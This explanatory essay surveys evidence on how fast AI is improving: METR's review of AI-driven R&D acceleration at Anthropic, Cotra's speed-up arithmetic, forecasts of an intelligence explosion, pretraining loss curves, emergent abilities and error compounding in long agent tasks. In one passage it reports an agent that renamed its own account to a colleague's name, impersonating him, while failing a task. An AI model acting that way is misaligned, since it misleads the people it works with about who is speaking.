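| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row shows how the result changes when METR changes its assumptions, for example about how task difficulty is distributed. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the published scores are compatible with almost no acceleration and with nearly a tripling. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

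METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff saw "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

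Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. The AECI scores give outsiders some basis for judging whether progress sped up, but the 80% figure rests almost entirely on METR's judgement.

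Bot Mutiny also describes problems with the process. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

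An earlier disclosure shows how much private evidence can matter. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two, the level at which a threshold in its safety policy applies. Brinsa reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two and described exceeding two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

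### A jump, a steeper slope or a late start

A single exceptional model could also make growth look twice as fast. The obvious candidate is Mythos, the generation of models that Anthropic introduced in the spring of 2026. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) uses a recent trend of about 29 AECI points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the earlier rate was about 15. If growth had stayed at 15 points a year except for one jump of nine points halfway through the year, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced scores from that year would still rise by almost 29 points. This is because a jump in the middle adds one and a half times its height to the line's rise over the year. Nine points is only about seven months of progress at the earlier rate.

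Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support a jump at Mythos with no other change. The unreleased models do not fit that explanation, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also found that including the unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

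A jump combined with a milder acceleration is much harder to rule out. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards, and found that it matched the data quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later raised the figure to 1.69. Both figures are relative to growth before Mythos, while METR's 1.9 is relative to growth before October 2025, so the difference between them is smaller than it seems. dprkay did not formally test which version fits better, and the margins of error are large enough that the apparent bend could be noise.

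Researchers need time to learn to use a better model, and the models they train with its help take months to finish. If Mythos caused the acceleration by speeding up research, scores should therefore start to climb faster some time after employees got access to it. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in the first Mythos model to human research, with no significant help from AI. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old rate.

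After METR's results came out, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested another explanation in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's public ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's sped up similarly in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so the two doublings do not combine to make the best overall score rise at four times its original rate. Anthropic may have got the full benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

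This would help explain why the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes all developers, because the earlier period then includes OpenAI's faster growth. METR's time horizons, which also cover several developers, also suggest a smaller acceleration. Lewis finds that the logarithm of the time horizon tracks the ECI fairly closely, so growth at 1.9 times the old rate should nearly halve the doubling time. METR's November figure showed no such drop from its January estimates, though the comparison is rough because the tasks and periods differ.

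A late start fits the timing of Anthropic's acceleration well, but METR had already allowed for non-AI causes in late 2025. METR claims that AI was keeping progress fast a year later, and most of the evidence for that is secret. If reinforcement learning was the main cause, growth should hold at the new rate or slow as the gains run out. If AI assistance was the main cause, growth should keep speeding up as the assistants improve.

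### From faster progress to faster researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers roughly tenfold. Cotra did not work on METR's investigation and had not seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra begins with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to provide all of the extra growth. Let c be the growth rate of training compute and s the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, both measured on a logarithmic scale. Overall growth is s + c. To make it a times as fast, algorithmic efficiency must grow at a new rate s′, where

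s′/s = a + (a − 1) · c/s

When a is 2 and c is between s/2 and s, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which is Cotra's range. Cotra then widens the range to 2–3 because both the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

To find better algorithms, researchers need time to think and write code, and computing power to run experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important and combines them with a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, which makes research output proportional to the square root of the product of labour and compute. If compute stays fixed, doubling output takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine, so the required speed-up of researchers is about four- to ninefold.

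Finally, Cotra allows for diminishing returns. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. Growth in staff and computing power used to compensate for this. Now that progress is faster while staff numbers grow at about the old rate, AI has to provide more and more labour to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that the necessary speed-up reaches about tenfold after several months.

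A tenfold speed-up is worth more than ten times as many staff, because a larger team has to coordinate more. Cotra compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a similar measure, "serial labor acceleration". A value of four means that AI is as useful to the company as if all its technical staff worked at four times their normal speed, including in meetings. In April 2026 Redwood Research considered a fourfold acceleration very unlikely.

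The result is very sensitive to the starting figure. Applying the first two premises to different values in METR's range, before any allowance for diminishing returns, gives:

| Speed-up of overall progress due to AI | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5–1.6 times | 2.1–2.6 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.1–2.4 times | 4.2–5.8 times |
| 2 times | 2.5–3 times | 6.3–9 times |
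| 3 times | 4–5 times | 16–25 times |

The row for 1.7 is closest to METR's own view, because METR attributes only about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derive the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The weight given to labour in the formula matters just as much. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, researchers would have to work 3.7 times as fast if that weight is 70%, and 21 times as fast if it is 30%.

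Other estimates of the speed-up vary widely. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra notes that this agrees well with the tenfold estimate, but METR treated it as very loose evidence. Anthropic also reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective speed, provided code quality had not fallen. This was Kwa's personal view, and others at METR disagreed.

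Cotra's first step also needs every AECI point to represent the same multiplication of effective compute. If a point now represents a smaller multiplication, perhaps because reinforcement learning raises benchmark scores more efficiently, AECI scores can rise twice as fast without effective compute growing twice as fast. Cotra is right that if AI caused most of a true doubling, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two, but the published evidence does not establish that there was such a doubling or that AI caused most of it.

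### Shorter timelines and an intelligence explosion

If researchers really are this much faster, the better models they build could speed them up again. Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation of this process leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that METR's results are strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than Davidson had expected, because current models are better at research and improving faster. Davidson considers the results weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after full automation until it produces superintelligence.

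An explosion with a fixed amount of computing power requires a feedback loop that keeps gaining strength. More capable models must provide more research labour, that labour must increase total research effort, and that effort must produce more capable models. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than before, because a moderate rise in ECI seems to have brought a large increase in labour. The last link looks slightly stronger, because some recent progress came from discoveries that were easier to make than expected.

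The middle link is the most doubtful. If AI has already doubled the rate of progress without faster growth in computing power, then a shortage of compute for experiments is not yet a hard limit, though it could become one. Researchers may also need larger training runs to discover algorithms that work only at a larger scale. Davidson thinks an explosion is far from inevitable, but expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without one.

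Davidson also points out that the acceleration still needs explaining even if AI's role in it is doubtful. Someone who thinks AI assistance contributed little must conclude that ordinary research effort produced more progress than expected, which strengthens the last link in the loop.

Lifland and colleagues went further in response to METR's results. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of an AI-caused speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026 below 4%. They say METR's investigation was the biggest reason for the change, so their new forecasts share its uncertainty, including about how much of the acceleration was a jump.

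### Why capability has no equal units

All of these estimates treat a point on the index as a fixed amount of progress, an assumption Gregory Lewis questions in his essay. In the ECI formula with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and so does going from 73% to 88%. These steps are equal because Epoch AI uses a logistic curve. Other curves can fit benchmark scores about as well but would space the models differently, and the scores alone don't show which spacing is correct.

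Time horizons have a natural unit, but Lewis argues that this does not make them a measure of capability. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was more than twice that of Opus 4.5. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two versions would have been larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially as it gets harder for them, so steady gains in a model's ability appear as exponential growth in the horizon. On that view, the straight line of the ECI and the steep curve of the time horizon show the same progress on different scales. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is direct evidence that multiplying the horizon by the same factor can correspond to very different increases in difficulty.

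Lewis also thinks that changes in the tests could explain the acceleration of 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared at about that time, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. Their slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. METR's set similarly combines very short tasks with longer ones, and models began to improve faster at around the point where they moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. The makeup of the tests could therefore have caused both accelerations, in which case they do not confirm each other. WeirdML, a single benchmark with no such change in its tasks, showed no acceleration. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive.

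Given this objection, "exponential" and "big leap" are incomplete descriptions unless the writer names the measure. For example, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows that the same benchmark results can imply a slight acceleration or a near tripling, depending on assumptions about task difficulty. METR's doubling time still has a definite meaning because it concerns hours of human work.

The objection that the scale may be stretched applies less to differences between companies than to the shape of a single curve. If the scale were stretched at some level, every company's line should bend upward when its models reached that level. OpenAI's line bent in 2024, when its scores were around 130, but Anthropic's public models rose from 130 to 146 between June 2024 and September 2025 without visibly speeding up. A stretched scale can't explain both, although a set of benchmarks that favours reasoning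 models might, because OpenAI had such models first.

The order of models also stays the same when the scores are rescaled, so comparisons in calendar time still hold. If a company's internal model has a score that no public model reaches until four months later, the company is four months ahead on every scale that keeps the models in the same order.

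## Pretraining loss as a measure of progress

Time horizons and benchmark indexes both depend on which tasks researchers choose, and the tasks eventually become too easy for the models. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures for pretraining loss, a measure that doesn't use tasks. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage of training and before reinforcement learning, so lower is better.

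### How the calculation works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xᵢ)

N is the number of tokens the model has to predict, and p(xᵢ) is the probability it gave to token i after seeing all the tokens before it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". With invented probabilities for two models, it comes out as follows:

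| | "really" | "like" | "chocolate" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 40% | 5% | 2.07 |
| Model B | 10% | 50% | 10% | 1.77 |

Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here 7.9 and 5.8, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model was choosing between. OpenAI's chart shows "log-perplexity", another name for the loss.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, by giving short codes to likely tokens and longer codes to unlikely ones. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of data. For instance, a model can better predict the next line of a program if it has worked out what the program is for.

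### Why loss does not saturate

A benchmark score stops rising once a model gets every answer right, but loss keeps falling as long as the model gives more probability to the correct next token, even if it already ranked that token first. Companies can also measure loss on private text, which is useful because training data often includes benchmark questions or close variants of them, according to Weights & Biases, a maker of tools for training models. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

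Developers have relied on loss for years. Larger training runs improved models so consistently that researchers called the pattern "scaling laws". Kaplan describes loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Loss also reflects better algorithms, which a count of computing operations does not measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

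Loss has a floor, because parts of any text are unpredictable, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable. Nobody knows where the floor is, so the size of an improvement is ambiguous. A fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.78 removes 13% of the error that could be removed if the floor is zero, but half of it if the floor is 0.66. The floor's position doesn't affect the order of the models or the date at which the curve bends.

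The floor also affects what counts as normal progress. Under the usual scaling laws, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by a constant fraction with each tenfold increase in computing power. If a company's computing power and algorithms improve at a steady exponential rate, its loss curve should therefore gradually flatten. A steepening loss curve is more surprising than a steepening curve on METR's chart.

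### OpenAI's data and METR's fit

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of held-out text from its own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, had a lower loss than the models released around it. Loss began to fall with GPT-5.3 in early 2026 and was far lower by GPT-6.2, and an unreleased model had a lower loss still.

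Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight segments to the pretraining loss of released models. The fitted loss falls by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, loss falls by 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

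A change of 0.12 is small for a single token. A loss of 0.90 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of 41%, and a loss of 0.78 raises this to 46%. But the gains multiply over longer passages, so the probability of an entire 100-token stretch of code rises by a factor of e¹², or about 160,000.

The figure of 7.1 is much less certain than it looks. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. There is less than a year of data after the break, and the earlier slope is so close to zero that small changes to it change the ratio a lot. With an earlier slope of 0.016 instead of 0.022, the same recent data would give a ratio of almost ten.

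### Possible errors in the measurement

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks from AI, worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. A small test set makes each model's measured loss less precise, but much of the error cancels out in comparisons between models, because they all predict the same text and an unusually easy or hard passage affects all of them.

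A stronger objection is that the test set is narrow. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) points out that any held-out collection is a mixture of different kinds of text, and measures how well models predict 546 of them. OpenAI's set covers one kind, code from a single company. Raschka expects some future gains to come from choices such as how much code to include in the training data. If OpenAI increased the amount of code in its training data from GPT-5.3 onwards, loss on this set would have fallen faster than loss on other text, and the chart would overstate the general improvement.

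Another objection, which Mowshowitz mentions, is that the chart may not correct for a change in tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the newer o200k for GPT-4o. Suppose that two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If the first model's tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the second's into 900, the average loss per token is 0.90 for the first model and 1.00 for the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

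The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to produce fewer tokens for the same text. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse than it was, which would hide some of the real progress since GPT-4 and could make the flat stretch look too flat. The tokenizer change could not have caused the 2026 drop two years later, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

### Catching up or speeding up

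Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, is a partial check on OpenAI's. It runs from Claude 1 to internal models, and its lowest point is for the most capable system Anthropic was using internally. Each company measures loss on its own data in its own way, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, not the loss values.

Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the preceding years while OpenAI's was relatively flat. A similar change at a second company makes it less likely that OpenAI's is purely an artefact, but Anthropic's change is too slight to be more than weak evidence for a sevenfold acceleration.

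The flat years also suggest a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then caught up. A model known as Spud appeared in about March 2026, around the time of the bend, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated research, and then trained successively larger models with computing power it had not yet been able to use. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been long enough for this, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months.

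gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but calls it the explanation to beat and faults METR for leaving it out. If it is right, the best guide to OpenAI's long-run pace is the average over both periods. METR's fitted line falls by roughly 0.19 between late 2022 and late 2026, or about 0.05 a year. That is twice the rate of the flat years but less than a third of the recent one. The milder bend in Anthropic's curve is what one would expect if catching up explains much of OpenAI's drop but not all of it. Once OpenAI has used up its backlog, its loss should fall more slowly again, and several more models may be necessary to see whether it does.

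### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's main objection to relying on loss is that models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do. Faisal and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) give the figures behind this, including scores on Anthropic's AECI. The last column adds the public index from Epoch AI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
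| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.8 |

Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Claude models' losses are on Anthropic's scale, so they can be compared only with each other.

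GPT-4o and o3 came out 11 months apart. Their losses differ by 0.002, which suggests that OpenAI built them on very similar pretrained models. Yet o3 scores 18 points higher on the public index. Scores on that index rose by about six points a year for models without reasoning training, so the gap equals about three years of progress at that pace. The last two columns agree closely, so the mismatch between loss and ability does not depend on Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

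Conversely, GPT-4.5 clearly had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, but o3 outscored it by about ten points, well beyond the margins of error. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing and took it as a sign that larger pretraining runs no longer paid off. Josh You of Epoch AI believed that OpenAI itself considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. But GPT-4.5 was among the strongest models without reasoning training. It scored nine points above GPT-4o, so the better pretraining had improved performance, though reasoning models then overshadowed the gain.

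Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. He attributes the large gains at nearly constant loss to large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI is more cautious about the cause, because within the same few months developers used more reinforcement learning, gave models more computing power when answering, and had them write out their reasoning. None of these changes would affect loss measured at the end of pretraining.

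### When the two measures disagree

OpenAI's models therefore improved a great deal while their loss stayed flat. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, OpenAI's score on the public ECI rose from 126 to 153. The acceleration that nostalgebraist finds in OpenAI's scores in 2024 came with no matching drop in loss.

In 2026, by contrast, loss fell much faster, but Techkoll reports that METR found no trend break at that point in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index. The public scores of OpenAI's main models show a similar pattern. They rose by 10.6 points in the year from o1 to GPT-5.2, and by 7.8 points in the seven months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 13 points a year. Those rates are hard to tell apart given the margins of error, and the difference between them is nowhere near sevenfold. However, the comparison stops in July and misses the later models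 with the lowest losses.

Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a note that had received less review than METR's full reports. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time in text that somebody else has written. To solve a benchmark problem, a model may write thousands of tokens of its own, trying an approach, noticing a mistake and starting again. The researchers suggest that models differ in how effectively they use these tokens, and that improving this can raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes. If so, OpenAI's models improved mainly in their use of tokens during the years when loss was flat, and more through better prediction in 2026. Their overall capabilities could have grown fairly steadily even though the balance between these two sources of improvement changed.

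The explanation is plausible but untested. One test would be to score old and new models under the same strict limit on how much they can write. If better prediction drove the gains of 2026, the newest models should keep most of their lead under that limit, whereas o3 should lose much of its lead over GPT-4o.

Benchmark scores may also lag behind improvements in pretraining loss. Raschka describes a model as gaining knowledge in pretraining and learning to use it in later training. If developers need months to work out the best reinforcement learning for a much stronger pretrained model, some of the benchmark gains from 2026's fall in loss would not appear until 2027.

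## Why steady improvement can show up as a sudden jump

Many tests give credit only for a completely correct result, so a score can jump while the underlying skill improves steadily. Researchers worked out the arithmetic behind this effect in a dispute over the language models of 2022, and it also explains part of the growth in time horizons. Models do learn some things abruptly, though, so it doesn't explain every jump.

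### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones do not. The definition compares models by their size and the computing power used to train them, not by date. On three-digit addition, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then did far better than chance. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and more compute.

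Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict these suddenly appearing abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. They also suspected that the way tasks were scored partly explained the jumps. On six of the tasks, as the models grew, they assigned more probability to the correct answer even at sizes where their scores had not begun to rise.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes these jumps mainly to how answers are scored. If a model gets each token of an L-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. A ten-token answer is then right 11% of the time when p is 0.80, 35% when it is 0.90, 60% when it is 0.95 and 90% when it is 0.99. If p rises smoothly as models grow, the share of fully correct answers stays near zero for a long time and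 then climbs steeply.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. The ability seemed to appear suddenly when only exact answers counted, and gradually when the same answers lost credit for each wrong token. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored slightly better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two scoring rules, either exact match or a multiple-choice rule that gives credit only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. On a question with four options, the probability of the correct option can rise from 5% to 24% without earning any credit, then earn full marks at 26% if the other three options share the rest equally.

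But a smoother score is not always more accurate. Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice rule with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that this score can improve when a model has learned nothing about the questions. With four options, a model that is always certain of the first one averages 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% averages 0.75, though it has only learned not to be overconfident.

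The scoring argument is strongest for tasks such as arithmetic, where an answer has many small parts. The jump is also predictable for these tasks, since anyone who tracks p in smaller models can estimate when p^L will rise sharply.

### How small gains make tasks much longer

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that has to complete many steps. If its reliability per step is r and any mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability rⁿ. Setting this to one half gives

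n = ln 0.5 / ln r

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general version, ln s / ln r, for any success rate s. It produces these lengths:

| Reliability per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 14 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 61% |
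| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 90% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% halves the error rate, which doubles the length of task a model can complete with 50% success from about 69 steps to 138. When errors are rare, this length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Time horizons can therefore grow exponentially if the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals. On a benchmark of single steps, the same progress would look like a slowdown, with scores of 99%, 99.5% and 99.75%.

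The formula also implies that compounding alone cannot take a model from near-certain failure to near-certain success on a task in a few weeks. To go from 10% success to 90%, the error rate has to fall about 22-fold, or 4.4 halvings, whatever the task's length, as long as errors are rare. If the error rate halves every 3.6 months, in line with METR's latest doubling time, that takes 16 months, and going from 10% to 50% takes about six. If a new model comes out every six months, the public could therefore see one model fail nine times in ten and the next succeed half the time, even though the pace of improvement had not changed.

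### When some steps are riskier than others

The calculation assumes that every step is equally reliable and that mistakes are independent and never corrected. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes are not independent even among the tokens in a sum.

Toby Ord applied the simplest version to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). It assumes that an agent runs the same risk of failure in each minute that a task would take a human. The agent's 50% time horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom, and its 80% horizon should be about a third as long. The model fitted the data fairly well, but the 80% horizons that METR measured were only about a fifth as long as the 50% ones.

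Later analyses, including one by Ord, took the shape of the curves as a sign that the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves cannot show this. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half carry 10%. An agent then completes 63% of ten-step tasks and 47% of twenty-step tasks. It fails 37% of tasks in the first ten steps and 25% of the remaining tasks in the next ten. The failure rate drops because the agent has already failed most of the riskier tasks, even though no task became safer.

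Experiments suggest that the risk of a mistake on each step often rises as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to look up one word per turn and add its number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, an open model from China, almost always got the first turn right, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model that got each turn right 99% of the time would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%.

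To find the cause, the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Larger models handled long records better, but not records full of mistakes. The planted mistakes did not affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Zhao's own four experiments tested two open models on identical first steps in shorter and longer tasks. In all four, the models did worse on those steps when the task had twice as many steps, largely because its instructions contained longer lists.

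Short tests can give little warning of failure on longer ones. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), the open model Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time on tasks of two or four steps, but only about one time in eight on tasks of 16 steps. If reliability were the same at every step, the 16-step result would imply 88% reliability per step and only 60% success on four steps. An improvement that stops mistakes from causing more mistakes could therefore lengthen the tasks a model can complete by more than constant reliability would predict.

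### Noticing and correcting mistakes

An agent that repairs its own mistakes can also do much better than the formula predicts. If it catches a share c of them before they do harm, its effective error rate per step is multiplied by 1 − c. For an agent that is 99% reliable per step, catching 90% of mistakes raises the task length at which it succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693. Catching 95% doubles that length, even though the agent still makes mistakes at the same rate.

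Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this to an extreme. Their system solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs. It needed over a million steps and made no errors. For each move, the system asked a model repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and has only one plausible wrong answer, the vote is right with probability

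pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

When p is 99%, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing the whole puzzle, and requiring a lead of four raises that to 99%. This small change in procedure turns a system that usually fails into one that almost always works, without any change to the model.

The puzzle is unusually suited to this because the researchers could divide it into tiny steps in advance and tell at once whether two answers matched. Voting also fails if the model tends to make the same mistake each time.

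Agents doing ordinary computer work miss most of their mistakes. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested six models on long tasks that involved several applications. The serious mistakes were usually bad decisions, which produced no error message and went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps. Without a hint, agents became aware of only 20–38% of their failures. None recovered once they had taken more than 25 steps after a mistake.

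The information needed to catch a mistake is often available. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs and found evidence against the original mistake in 72% of them. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. The paper also describes an earlier case in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited for 81 turns. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to classify the failures. They studied only failed runs, so their figures don't show how often agents recover.

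Recovery also gets harder as tasks grow. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on simulated business tasks of increasing size. When a piece of work failed a check, the agents fixed it within three more attempts 84% of the time on the smallest tasks and 70% on the largest. The share c in the calculation above therefore falls as tasks get longer, and extrapolating from short tasks is risky even for an agent that corrects itself well.

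### Abrupt learning

Some jumps remain even when the scoring is smooth. One possible cause is that a model below a certain size cannot perform a task at all. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives the example of a retrieval problem that a model cannot solve unless it has enough layers.

Models can also learn abruptly during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied small language models of five sizes, with ten training runs per size that differed only in their random starting point. On a task that required repeating an earlier pattern, the probability a model gave the right answer stayed very low, then shot up between two saved versions of the model. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the jump.

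The researchers traced the jump to attention, the mechanism by which a model selects which earlier tokens to use. When they copied the attention patterns of up to 16 components from the version after the jump into the version before it, the earlier version gained most of the ability. Larger models made the jump sooner on average, but the timing varied from run to run, and some smaller models never learned the task.

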